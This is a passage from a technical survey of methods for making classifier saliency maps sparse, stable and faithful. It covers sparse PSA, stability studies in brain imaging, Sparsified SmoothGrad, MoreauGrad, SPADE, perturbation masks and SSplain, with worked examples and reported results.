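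Two findings complicate the idea of a sparse map for each class. Many maps spanned large parts of the brain, so if the network used widespread activity, a strong sparsity penalty would have hidden it. The first maps were also similar across tasks, as were the second maps, while some of the third maps were specific to their task. So the direction a class output is most sensitive to may have little to do with what distinguishes that class. A viewer who saw only the first map for "motor" might mistake a general pattern for one specific to that task.

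These maps had no sparsity penalty. The published pictures look selective because the researchers applied a display threshold, colouring only regions at least one standard deviation from the mean. In 2014 they said they were developing a version of PSA based on the group lasso, a regression method that uses the group norm to keep or drop whole sets of variables. They hoped it would pick out organs or geographical areas instead of scattered points. The 2015 application achieved part of this more simply by averaging within each of 116 regions beforehand, so each region appears in the map as a unit.

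The mathematics for a structured version of sparse PSA already existed. Jenatton and colleagues, whose paper was the model for sparse PSA, defined their groups as all the half-planes of the pixel grid, such as everything to the left of a given column or above a given row. Their penalty sets some half-planes to zero, and the remaining pixels form a rectangle. Adding diagonal half-planes allows other compact shapes. On photographs of faces, *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011) found that this method selected compact areas corresponding to natural parts of a face, while a standard alternative gave sparse but scattered patterns. One could replace the photographs with gradients, as sparse PSA does. The ordinary L1 version uses no information about which pixels are neighbours, so any compact region in a sparse PSA map comes from the gradients.

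### Sparse but unstable

Later work in brain imaging focused on the more basic problem that a sparse map may change completely when the data change slightly. Conroy, Walz and Sajda (2013), in *Fast Bootstrapping and Permutation Testing for Assessing Reproducibility and Interpretability*, note that small changes to the training set can produce classifiers that are equally accurate but select very different voxels (three-dimensional pixels).

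Correlated voxels are a major cause of instability in sparse maps. If two neighbouring voxels carry the same signal, a classifier can give a weight of 1 to either of them or 0.5 to each, and the L1 norm is 1 in all three cases. Small random variations in the data then determine which voxel appears in the map. A squared penalty favours the even split, because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1². The elastic net, which adds a squared penalty to the L1 norm, therefore tends to keep correlated voxels together.

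Baldassarre, Pontil and Mourão-Miranda (2017), in *Sparsity Is Better with Stability*, measured the effect with scans of 16 men who looked at pleasant and unpleasant pictures. Their classifiers were linear, with one coefficient for each of 122,128 voxels. A linear classifier's score has the same gradient at every scan, so the coefficients are already the shared map. The penalty applied during training, so the classifier doesn't use any voxel whose coefficient is zero.

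They trained each classifier 16 times, leaving out one man each time, and measured how much the sets of non-zero voxels overlapped, corrected for chance. They chose the penalty strengths in three ways: for the best accuracy alone, the best combination of accuracy and corrected overlap, and the best combination of accuracy and correlation between the coefficients. The table compares the first two.

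| Penalty | Strength chosen for | Accuracy | Non-zero voxels | Corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (lasso) | accuracy | 86.3% | 0.64% | 52% |
| L1 (lasso) | accuracy and overlap | 82.1% | 0.25% | 59% |
| Elastic net | accuracy | 88.0% | 84% | 2% |
| Elastic net | accuracy and overlap | 84.1% | 3.0% | 81% |
| L1 and total variation | accuracy | 85.9% | 12% | 20% |
| L1 and total variation | accuracy and overlap | 81.0% | 2.6% | 67% |

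When Baldassarre and colleagues selected models by accuracy alone, the three classifiers were within 2.1 percentage points of each other, but their maps covered anywhere from under 1% of the brain to most of it. Accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how sparse a map should be. Adding overlap as a criterion lowered each method's accuracy by 4 to 5 points, a loss they did not find statistically significant, and made the maps much more alike. Combining accuracy with correlation did not make the maps much more alike. With overlap included, the main clusters for every sparse method were in essentially the same five regions, including areas known to be involved in vision and emotion. The elastic net gave the most stable maps, using 3% of voxels, while the lasso gave the sparsest maps, which were less stable.

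The corrected overlap favours sparse maps, though. If two maps have the same non-zero voxels, and these make up 84% of the brain, they score only 16% after the correction for chance. The elastic net's dense maps scored 2%, but their coefficients correlated at 92% between rounds, so the low score doesn't mean the maps were erratic. However, any two rounds shared 14 of their 15 training subjects, which makes this an easier test than the one with separate halves in the checkerboard study.

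In *Model sparsity and brain pattern interpretation of classification models in neuroimaging*, Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues (2012) measured accuracy and reproducibility separately for three kinds of classifier. They found a trade-off between the two, and showed that maximising accuracy alone could miss known parts of brain networks, whether the penalty was L1 or squared. *Sparse network-based models for patient classification using fMRI* later used accuracy and stability together to set the strength of its L1 penalty.

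For sparse PSA, the same approach would be a better way to choose λ than judging how the maps look. Refitting the maps from new starting points, or to gradients from another half of the images, would show whether the method describes one trained classifier consistently. Retraining the classifier on other data would show whether the maps describe anything beyond that classifier. Koyamada and colleagues ran the second test for their dense brain maps, but reported neither test for the sparse maps of digits.

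## How can the gradient map of a single image be made sparse?

Ordinary photographs are not aligned with one another the way brain scans are, so each needs its own map. The methods below change only how the map is computed, not the trained classifier.

### Keeping the largest entries

The simplest method keeps the k gradient entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. The result is the closest map to the original, in Euclidean distance, among all maps with at most k non-zero entries. The method leaves the surviving values unchanged, as an L0 penalty does, but lets the user fix the number of marked pixels in advance.

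Fixing k is also a weakness. If k is 10% of the image, the map marks 10% of it whether the classifier relied on one small detail or on the whole scene. The sharp cut-off is another problem, because entries of 0.101 and 0.099 on either side of it can swap places after a tiny change to the image. An attacker can make such changes on purpose. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) shows a small alteration that greatly distorts the gradient map without changing the predicted class.

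### Sparsified SmoothGrad

Their defence, Sparsified SmoothGrad, averages sparse gradient maps over thousands of copies of the image, each with random noise added. For each copy, it computes the absolute gradient, then sets the largest 10% of entries to 1 and the others to 0. Each entry in the average is the share of copies in which it made the top 10%.

Despite the method's name, the final map need not be very sparse. An entry is exactly zero only if it was outside the top 10% in every copy. The map shows how reliably each entry ranks near the top, and this reliability makes a guarantee possible.

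The guarantee, or certificate, concerns any change to the image whose Euclidean length is at most ρ. Let σ be the strength of the noise and Φ(t) the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. With an unlimited number of noisy copies, an entry with value z stays ahead of every entry whose value is at most

L(z) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − 2ρ/σ)

The factor of 2 is needed because the change can lower one entry while raising another, each by up to ρ/σ on the Φ⁻¹ scale. For ρ = 0.03 and σ = 0.2, an entry with value 0.90 still ranks above any entry at 0.84 or below.

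Levine and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about the top K entries as a group. Suppose K is 100 and the 80th entry is certain to stay ahead of the 120th and all those below it. Then at least 80 of the original top 100 must remain in the top 100. Otherwise, at least 21 new entries would have joined the top 100, and at least one of them would have come from below 120th place and overtaken an entry that was certain to stay ahead of it.

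In practice, the average uses a limited number of copies, so the certificate must allow for sampling error and holds only with a chosen probability, such as 95%. With the 50 copies usual for SmoothGrad, this error is up to 0.395 for each entry in the map of a standard ImageNet photograph, and an entry at 0.90 has no guarantee. Levine and colleagues therefore used 8,192 copies, which reduces the error to 0.031. The entry at 0.90 is then guaranteed to stay ranked above those at about 0.76 or below.

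In tests on 64 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, Sparsified SmoothGrad gave useful certified guarantees. Ordinary SmoothGrad, scaled so that its values lie between 0 and 1, gave practically none, even with 8,192 noisy copies of each image. A variant that set the bottom 90% of entries to zero but kept the relative sizes of the others did almost as badly. Also capping the top 1% at a common value brought the results close to those of the full method. Without the cap, a few very large entries had probably caused the scaling to push the rest close to zero, leaving the differences between them too small to certify.

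The certificates cover only very small changes to the image. At ρ = 0.03, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker who had to save the result as an ordinary 8-bit image could alter at most 58 of its 150,528 colour values. Levine and colleagues also attacked the maps directly, with larger changes, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The capped variant kept more of its top entries than SmoothGrad did, but only about as many as a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients. That version's certificates are close to zero, so a map without a certificate is not necessarily fragile.

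The later *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies pixels individually, using any attribution method. It marks the top K% of pixels in each of 100 noisy copies of an image. It then labels a pixel "important" if the pixel is in the top K% in reliably more than 75% of the copies, "unimportant" if it is outside the top K% in reliably more than 75%, and leaves it undecided otherwise. The paper tests 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet networks on 100 photographs. At the input layer of a ResNet-18, almost no pixels could be labeled for the simple gradient or integrated gradients, while RISE, which averages random masks, had the most certified pixels.

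A certified "unimportant" label can mean little when K is small. A random ranking puts a given pixel outside the top 5% in about 95% of copies, so with enough copies nearly every pixel would be certified unimportant. Pixels are less likely to be labeled "important" by chance.

### MoreauGrad

Zhang and Farnia (2023), in *MoreauGrad*, smooth the classifier's score by optimisation instead of averaging over noise. For a score g and an image x, they look for a nearby image x̃ with a lower score, with a charge for moving away from x:

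gᵖ(x) = minimum over x̃ of g(x̃) + ‖x̃ − x‖²/(2ρ)

Here ρ is no longer the size of an attack. It sets how cheap it is to move, and a larger ρ lets x̃ move further. The function gᵖ is the Moreau envelope of g, a standard tool in optimisation, and the MoreauGrad map is its gradient. If x* is the best x̃ and g has a derivative there, then

∇gᵖ(x) = (x − x*)/ρ = ∇g(x*)

The map is therefore the difference between two images, divided by ρ. It is also the classifier's ordinary gradient, evaluated at x* rather than at x.

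For example, the slope of g(x) = |x| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, and the envelope smooths this jump. When x lies within ρ of zero, x* is zero, so the envelope's slope is x/ρ, which rises steadily from −1 to 1 across an interval of width 2ρ.

This works only for some kinds of bend. The one-input network from earlier, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and is flat afterwards. With ρ = 1, its envelope rises until x = 1.5 and is then flat, so the gradient still jumps from 1 to 0. Zhang and Farnia exclude such cases by requiring g to be λ-weakly convex, meaning that adding (λ/2)‖x‖² to g makes it convex. Roughly, λ limits how sharply the score can bend downwards, and no λ is large enough to allow a downward corner.

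If 0 < ρ < 1/λ, the charge for moving outweighs any downward bend, so there is a single best x*, and it shifts only gradually as x changes. For any change to the image of length at most ε, the map then changes by at most

ε / min(ρ, 1/λ − ρ)

The bound is tightest at ρ = 1/(2λ), where it equals 2λε. It is most useful for scores with sharp upward bends, such as |x|, whose raw gradient has no such bound. For scores that bend downward, the envelope's gradient can change faster than the raw gradient. For example, the gradient of −(λ/2)x² changes by λ per unit of x, but the envelope's gradient changes by 2λ when ρ = 1/(2λ).

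For networks that don't meet the condition, Zhang and Farnia propose first averaging the score over random noise. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, noise of strength σ makes it L/σ-weakly convex. But when the input changes by ε, this averaging also limits the change in the SmoothGrad gradient to Lε/σ, while the best bound for MoreauGrad after the same averaging is 2Lε/σ. MoreauGrad therefore has no theoretical advantage over SmoothGrad in this case.

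### Adding the sparsity penalty

Sparse MoreauGrad adds a second charge, the L1 norm of the change to the image:

minimum over x̃ of g(x̃) + ‖x̃ − x‖²/(2ρ) + η‖x̃ − x‖₁

The map is (x* − x)/ρ, which has the opposite sign to the plain version. The penalty leaves most pixels of x* identical to those of x, so the map is zero there. Group-Sparse MoreauGrad instead uses the group norm, with patches of adjacent pixels as the groups. Both versions have the same robustness bound as plain MoreauGrad.

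For a linear score with weights (0.9, −0.4, 0.1) and η = 0.2, the method minimises wd + d²/(2ρ) + η|d| separately for each pixel, where w is the pixel's weight and d is the change in its value. Substituting z = d/ρ turns this into ρ(½(z + w)² + η|z|) plus a constant, which soft-thresholding minimises. The map z is therefore (−0.7, 0.2, 0). Reversing its sign gives the soft-thresholded gradient, (0.7, −0.2, 0), which does not depend on ρ.

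For a non-linear network, the corresponding formula is

map = −(∇g(x*) soft-thresholded by η)

Unlike ordinary soft-thresholding, Sparse MoreauGrad uses the gradient at x*, where the marked pixels have already changed. Suppose two pixels have brightness a and b, and the score is a + b − ab, a smooth version of "a or b". At a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, the gradient is (0.1, 0.5), and soft-thresholding it by 0.2 gives (0, 0.3). The first pixel looks unimportant because the second is bright enough to keep the score high almost alone. Sparse MoreauGrad with ρ = 0.5 darkens the second pixel to about 0.73, which makes the score depend more on the first. The map becomes about (0.07, 0.33), ignoring the sign, so it now includes the first pixel.

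The method doesn't solve the problem of flat regions. If every entry of the gradient at x is at most η in absolute value, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged, and the map is blank.

### The algorithm and its two settings

Zhang and Farnia find x* by proximal gradient descent, which alternates between an ordinary gradient step and soft-thresholding. Starting from x̃ = x, with a step size γ, each round has three parts:

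1. Compute the gradient of the score at the current x̃, averaged over noisy copies if the network needs smoothing.
2. Replace x̃ with x̃ − γ(∇g(x̃) + (x̃ − x)/ρ). This lowers the score while pulling the image back towards x.
3. Soft-threshold the difference x̃ − x by γη and add the result to x. The group version thresholds whole blocks.

After the last round, the algorithm returns (x̃ − x)/ρ. In the first round, x̃ equals x, so that round produces the soft-thresholded gradient at x, multiplied by a constant. Only the later rounds go beyond simple thresholding, and each requires at least one more pass through the network.

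As ρ approaches zero, the plain map approaches the simple gradient. Zhang and Farnia found that maps looked better as ρ rose from 0 to 1, but could get worse when ρ was much larger and the optimisation became difficult. They set ρ by a rule of thumb based on image size, which gave 1 for their data. The robustness bound therefore applies to their networks only if λ is below 1. Raising η from 0.001 to 0.015 in their examples gave sparser maps. The right value depends on the scale of the network's scores.

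### How well MoreauGrad resisted attack

Zhang and Farnia tested their method on three collections of photographs.

| Collection | Classes | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet-18 with softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | ResNet-18 with softplus |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | EfficientNet-b0, already trained |

Experiments on MoreauGrad used the attack of Levine and colleagues, which searches for a small change to the image that makes the most salient pixels less salient while keeping the predicted class the same. Three measures compared the maps before and after the attack: the Euclidean distance between the maps, each scaled to length 1; the share of the most salient pixels that remained salient; and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which estimates how alike two images look. On these measures, MoreauGrad outperformed the simple gradient, integrated gradients,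 SmoothGrad, Sparsified SmoothGrad and two other methods.

SSIM can overstate the similarity of sparse maps, since two mostly empty images score as similar even if their few marks are in different places. Gong and colleagues saw this when they compared Sparsified SmoothGrad maps from two networks trained from different random initializations. SSIM was high, but the marked regions were different. The share of surviving pixels is a safer measure for these methods.

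The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, SmoothGrad followed by soft-thresholding. This combination produces sparse maps and keeps SmoothGrad's tighter bound, because soft-thresholding never moves two maps further apart. Including it would show whether the search for x* is worth the extra computation.

All three measures concern stability, not whether the marked pixels drove the output. Zhang and Farnia address that question with examples. Their network misclassified a photograph of a gas pump as a tricycle, and the sparse map marked a person between two wheels. In a photograph of a church misclassified as a restaurant, the map marked people sitting on benches. These are plausible explanations of the errors, but removing the people and running the network again would have been a stronger test.

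*MoreauPruner* (2024) later applied the penalised envelope to the weights of large language models, to help decide which weights to remove.

### Pruning the network for one image

Removing weights can also help explain an image. In *SPADE*, Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023) observe that a single unit in a network often responds to unrelated things, such as car parts and cat paws. When the image shows a cat, the connections that serve cars only clutter the map. SPADE therefore removes as many unneeded connections as possible from a copy of the network before computing the map.

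It first makes altered versions of the image by cropping it, changing its colours and hiding random parts. It runs them through the network and records the inputs X and outputs Y of every layer. For each layer, it then looks for new weights W that minimise

‖WX − Y‖², with only a set share of the weights non-zero

SPADE's pruned copy of the network behaves much like the original on this image and works with any saliency method. The original network remains in use, unchanged. SPADE makes the copy sparse but does not force the map to contain zeros, so the map becomes sparse only indirectly, if at all.

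To test it, Moakhar and colleagues further trained a ResNet-50 on images with an emoji added and the label changed, until the emoji alone could trigger the wrong class. A good map of such an image should mark the emoji. They scored each map by the percentage chance that a random emoji pixel ranks above a random pixel elsewhere. They also ran insertion and deletion tests on unaltered photographs, using a faster version called FastSPADE. The table gives the scores without and with pruning. Higher is better except for deletion.

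| Saliency method | Emoji test | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 87.9 → 96.2 | 29.9 → 34.3 | 15.0 → 12.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 89.6 → 96.1 | 41.1 → 43.9 | 8.8 → 7.0 |
| Occlusion (hides one patch at a time) | 88.3 → 95.4 | 32.8 → 49.0 | 11.6 → 9.6 |
| LIME (fits a simple model to hidden regions) | 90.7 → 95.5 | 73.2 → 65.4 | 14.7 → 16.3 |
| Mean of ten methods | 91.0 → 96.6 | 44.2 → 47.2 | 10.6 → 9.8 |

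All ten methods improved on the emoji test, and the mean error fell by more than half. But the researchers had tuned the amount of pruning for each method on this kind of test, and a single emoji is an unusually compact cause. The gains on ordinary photographs were smaller. Insertion improved for eight methods and deletion for seven, and more than half of the mean gain in insertion came from occlusion. LIME, which had the best insertion score before pruning, got worse on both tests.

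Moakhar and colleagues also asked 24 volunteers to use synthetic images that most excite a class unit to decide which of two regions in a photograph had activated it. The volunteers chose the region marked by Score-CAM, another saliency method, in 56.7% of cases with the original network and 69.8% with SPADE. Part of the gain came from fewer people being undecided, but agreement with Score-CAM among those who chose a region also rose, from 73.6% to 79.9%. The experiment tested these synthetic images rather than saliency maps, so it is only indirect evidence that people would understand the maps better with SPADE.

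The most accurate version of SPADE takes over 16 minutes per image on one graphics processor. FastSPADE takes about 23 seconds, or 3 seconds per image in batches of 25. Pruning the network once for all images would avoid this delay. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) does this and measures the sparsity and faithfulness of gradient maps at different stages of pruning. As with retraining, though, the maps then describe a different classifier.

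### Is the result still a gradient map?

Gong and colleagues object that such post-processing changes the definition of the map and often makes it less faithful to the simple gradient. They instead train classifiers to have sparse gradients.

The objection is factually correct. Sparsified SmoothGrad shows how often a pixel ranks near the top, MoreauGrad shows a gradient at a different image, and SPADE shows a gradient from a different network. Someone who wants the exact derivatives at one image needs the raw gradient. But most people who look at a saliency map want to know what the classifier relied on, and for them a difference from the raw gradient is not in itself an error. Zhang and Farnia found that integrated gradients also differ considerably from the raw gradient, with a distance of 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.40 on ImageNet, and that MoreauGrad and SmoothGrad differ from it by similar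 amounts.

Defenders of post-processing can also argue that the raw gradient is too unstable to be a good standard. The study by Anani and colleagues, which found almost no certifiable pixels, supports this, and so do the attacks. A map that changes completely when the image changes invisibly can't explain well why the classifier gives both images the same label.

A stable replacement can still be wrong. Anani and colleagues also computed gradients at the last layer of a ResNet-18, where the maps had almost the same grid pattern for every image. These maps were among the most robust, but when the researchers joined four photographs into one picture, the maps located the relevant photograph no better than chance. The few pixels the researchers could certify in the raw input gradient were mostly in the right photograph.

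The defence also does not justify any particular number of zeros. *SSplain* (2025), a method for explaining diagnoses of an eye disease in premature babies, explicitly limits the number of non-zero values, though in a mask rather than a gradient. Tightening the limit from 75% to 10% of the image's non-zero pixels worsened both the insertion and deletion scores, so some of the removed values had evidently carried information about the decision.

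## How small a part of an image is enough for the classifier's decision?

A derivative describes how the classifier responds to a tiny change in a pixel, but not whether it could have given the same answer without that pixel. An optimiser can test this by searching for the smallest mask m that keeps enough of the image for the classifier to give the same answer. As before, x̃ is the masked image, with the hidden parts replaced by a filler such as blur or grey.

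### Keeping evidence and deleting it

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, described two searches that sound alike but can give different answers. In the preservation game, the optimiser keeps as little of the image as possible while holding up the class score:

minimise λ‖m‖₁ − S(x̃)

In the deletion game, it removes as little as possible while bringing the score down:

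minimise λ‖1 − m‖₁ + S(x̃)

The L1 norm of 1 − m is the total amount that the mask removes.

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, define the regions these searches try to find. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that allows a confident classification on its own, and the smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. Which is larger depends on how the classifier combines evidence. In the earlier cat example, either eye was sufficient, so both had to be removed to prevent a confident classification. If the classifier needed both eyes, removing one would be enough. In a photograph of seals, a small patch with part of one face and its whiskers gave over 90% confidence, but the destroying region was much larger because every seal had to be removed.

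Neither game works well in this plain form. A mask for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph has 50,176 values, and an optimiser free to set them all tends to find patterns that disrupt the network's output instead of finding the evidence the network normally uses. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask drew swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp marks to the sky instead of deleting the pole that the classifier had recognised. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that makes an almost invisible change to a photograph of a tabby cat but stops the classifier from recognising the cat. The L1 penalty does not prevent such masks, because they remove very little.

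Fong and Vedaldi therefore restricted the masks. They optimised only 28 by 28 values and enlarged the result eightfold. They shifted the image and the mask against each other by up to three pixels at random, so that a pattern had to work in several positions, and they added a total variation term. (Other researchers put the mask on an image's wavelet coefficients instead of its pixels.) The deletion game became

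minimise λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ × (sum of |∇m|³) + average over shifts of S(x̃)

where ∇m is the difference between neighbouring mask values. Ordinary total variation charges the same for a single jump from 0 to 1 as for four steps of 0.25. With the differences cubed, the jump costs 1 and the four steps cost about 0.06 in total, so the masks have soft edges.

Anyone can check a mask by editing the image, which is an advantage over a gradient map. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask marked a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Hiding the spoon by hand lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" more than hiding the jar, and the training photographs for this class appeared to contain more spoons than jars. On a photograph of a truck, another saliency method had marked the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. However, Fong and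 Vedaldi found that the mask method failed to mark very small objects, and they blamed the L1 and total variation penalties.

Dabkowski and Gal look for one mask that is both sufficient and destroying:

minimise λ₁ × (total variation) + λ₂ × (average of m) − log p(kept part) + λ₃ × p(remainder)^λ₄

Here p is the probability of the class. With λ₄ set to 0.3 for ImageNet, cutting the remainder's probability from 1% to 0.1% still halves the last term, so removing faint traces of the object can still lower the loss.

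Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network on 250,000 photographs to predict the mask, instead of solving this problem separately for every image. The network can process more than a hundred images per second. At first it ignored the class it was given and always marked the most prominent object. They corrected this by supplying a wrong class 30% of the time and penalising any mask that wasn't empty. They argue that a network trained on many images is less able to produce adversarial patterns than an optimiser working on one. But the network's masks depend on what usually matters in photographs of a class, so an unusual reason for a particular decision is easier to miss.

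### How the penalty weight shapes the answer

Suppose an image has two regions, A and B. The classifier's score is 0.90 with both visible, 0.85 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.05 with neither. The preservation game maximises the score minus λ times the number of regions kept. Adding B to A raises the score by only 0.05, so the optimiser keeps both regions only if λ is below 0.05. Keeping A alone raises the score by 0.80 compared with keeping neither, so the optimiser keeps only A if λ is between 0.05 and 0.80, and neither region if λ is higher.

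The deletion game has different thresholds. Removing A leaves a score of 0.20, and removing B as well lowers it by another 0.15.

| λ | Regions kept in the preservation game | Regions removed in the deletion game |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | A and B | A and B |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | A | A and B |
| 0.15 to 0.70 | A | A |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | A | none |
| above 0.80 | none | none |

At λ = 0.1, one map marks only A and the other marks both regions, though the classifier, the image and the penalty are the same. Whether B "matters" therefore depends on the choice of game and of λ, the penalty per region. Because λ is in units of the score, copying it from one network to another can change the maps considerably.

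Some masks are not selected at any value of λ. If the score for A alone falls to 0.30 and the other scores stay the same, A beats the empty mask only when λ is below 0.25 and beats keeping both regions only when λ is above 0.60. No λ meets both conditions, so the preservation game jumps from two regions to none at λ = 0.425 and never selects A. Under a limit of one region, it would select A.

### Fixing the area instead

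In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) fix the share a of the image that the mask keeps, instead of penalizing the mask's size. They object that the classifier's score, the mask's size and its smoothness have no common unit, so there is no clear way to compare masks made with different weights. They look for the smooth mask of the chosen size with the highest score and call it an extremal perturbation.

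Enforcing the area is harder than it sounds. If the optimiser only had to make the mask values add up to the right total, it could keep half of a four-pixel image by setting every pixel to 0.5. Fong and colleagues use a ranking loss, which sorts the mask values and compares them with a sorted list of zeros and ones:

R(m) = ‖sort(m) − (0, …, 0, 1, …, 1)‖²

The fraction of ones in the target is a. For a = ½ and the mask (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1), the sorted values are (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9) and the target is (0, 0, 1, 1). The loss is the sum of the squared differences, 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22. The even mask (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 1. Minimising the loss pushes the two largest values up to 1 and the two smallest down to 0, wherever they are in the image.

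This loss also has a weight, but the user doesn't have to balance it against anything. Fong and colleagues make it as large as numerical stability allows, starting at 300 and doubling it twice over 1,600 steps, so that the mask meets the area limit almost exactly.

The mask is also smooth by construction, so roughness needs no penalty. It starts as a coarse grid of values, and each value spreads to its neighbours through a bump-shaped kernel. Ordinary blurring would average the contributions, turning (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) into something like (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0), with no pixel fully visible. Taking the largest contribution instead gives (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), which keeps the centre fully visible.

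To find the smallest sufficient area, Fong and colleagues compute masks for 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image and take the smallest that reaches a required score, which they set to the score of the complete image. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than showing all of it. In 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew towards the smallest sufficient one, so evidence for the class usually builds up steadily as more of the image is shown.

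The user must still choose the required score, though this is easier to understand than λ. In the first two-region example, reaching a score of 0.90 takes both regions, while reaching 90% of that, or 0.81, takes only A. The definition also implies that no smaller mask would have been enough, but in practice this holds only among smooth masks of the areas tested, and only if the optimiser found the best mask of each size.

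Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, again use a penalty but apply it to the area limit itself. Their optimiser adjusts this limit, α, along with the mask, subject to a penalty of 2α. It makes the raw mask values positive, rescales them so that their average is α, and caps them at 1. Raising one pixel's value therefore lowers the others, which tends to produce mask values close to 0 or 1 without a ranking loss.

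### Counting pixels with random gates

An L0 penalty would count the kept pixels directly, but Hurley and Rickard noted that a count gives an optimiser no direction to move in. *Neural Image Compression and Explanation* (Li and Ji, 2019) avoids this problem by giving each pixel a random gate that is open with probability π and closed otherwise. The expected number of open gates is the sum of these probabilities, which changes smoothly, so an optimiser can lower it by gradient descent.

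The gates' effect on the classifier is harder to differentiate because each gate is either open or closed. Li and Ji therefore use softened gates. For each pixel, the method draws a random number between 0 and 1, combines it with an adjustable setting, and converts the result into a value between −0.1 and 1.1. It then sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With the usual parameters, the gate is at least partly open 83% of the time at a setting of 0, but only 8% of the time at −4. The optimiser adjusts the setting, and a smoothness term discourages isolated pixels.

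Li and Ji train the classifier together with the network that produces the masks because they also want to compress images by storing the unimportant parts at low resolution. This adapts the classifier to masked images, so explaining an existing classifier would require keeping its weights fixed.

### What to put in place of the hidden pixels

Whether part of an image is enough depends on what fills the hidden area, because any filler can itself be evidence. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a plain green patch, which might suggest grass and so raise the probability of "giraffe". Blur avoids hard edges but removes too little from scenes that are already smooth, such as a seashore. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds that a blurred region usually keeps its average colour and can pick up some of the content just outside it. The paper also uses a white filler for objects whose colour is close to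 black.

An unnatural filler can make a sufficient region look insufficient. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) shows a photograph of a car with only the background masked out. The classifier's probability for the car fell by almost 100%, to 0.003. A preservation game with that filler would have to keep much of the background, and the map would suggest that the classifier relies on the background.

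The outline of a mask can affect a classifier's decision. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) describes a test in which hiding random 16 by 16 patches reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy faster than hiding the most salient regions first. If only the hidden content mattered, hiding the salient regions should have reduced accuracy faster. Grey filler lowered accuracy less than black did, and training the network on images with grey patches made the problem much smaller. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blur also biases ResNets, though less than a fixed colour does.

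Agarwal and Nguyen use inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) recommends it for fields where unrealistic images make an explanation hard to accept, and cites medical studies that replaced lesions with healthy-looking tissue. But the map then depends on the inpainter as well as the classifier. If the inpainter fills a gap on a road with another car, the original car will seem unnecessary.

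Varying the filler can also prevent the mask from adapting to one particular kind. Dabkowski and Gal used a blurred copy half of the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, which greatly improved their masks. *EXP-CAM* (2025) fills the hidden area with random noise and requires the classifier to return the same label, so the kept pixels must be enough in many different surroundings. Trędowicz and colleagues mix blur with a heavily distorted copy of the same image, so that leftover colours and textures can mislead the classifier. In their formula, however, the budget α also sets the share of the distorted copy in fully hidden areas, so as the mask shrinks, the filler becomes closer to plain blur and the classifier's task becomes easier.

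Fong and Vedaldi tested whether their masks depended on what filled the hidden parts of the image. They found masks using blur, simplified them, and applied them to 5,000 photographs with blur, noise or a constant colour as the filler. The class probability dropped quickly with all three, so the masks covered regions that mattered whichever of these fillers was used. However, a deletion mask that works with several fillers is not necessarily the smallest one for each.

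### SSplain and the vessels of the retina

*SSplain* applies a hard limit to a medical problem, retinopathy of prematurity. This eye disease of premature babies makes the blood vessels of the retina wider and more twisted, and doctors judge its severity by those two signs. The images are segmented photographs of the retina, in which software has set everything except the vessels to black. The mask M solves

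minimise loss(f(X × M), y) + λ × (total variation of M)

subject to three rules: at most α₀ entries are non-zero, every entry lies between 0 and 1, and only vessel pixels may be non-zero. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier f gives the true diagnosis y a high probability. An alternative version limits the L1 norm instead of the count.

Gradient descent can't handle a limit on the number of non-zero entries. The developers use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits the problem into easier parts by keeping several copies of the mask. M lowers the loss, M₁ obeys the sparsity limit and M₂ obeys the range. Two further arrays, U₁ and U₂, record how far M has disagreed with each copy. A round has three steps:

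1. Use gradient descent to lower the loss, the total variation and (ρ/2)‖M − Mᵢ + Uᵢ‖² for both copies. The last part pulls M towards M₁ and M₂.
2. Set M₁ to M + U₁ with only the α₀ largest entries kept. Set M₂ to M + U₂ with negative values raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1.
3. Add ρ(M − Mᵢ) to each Uᵢ, so that a disagreement that persists pulls harder in the next round.

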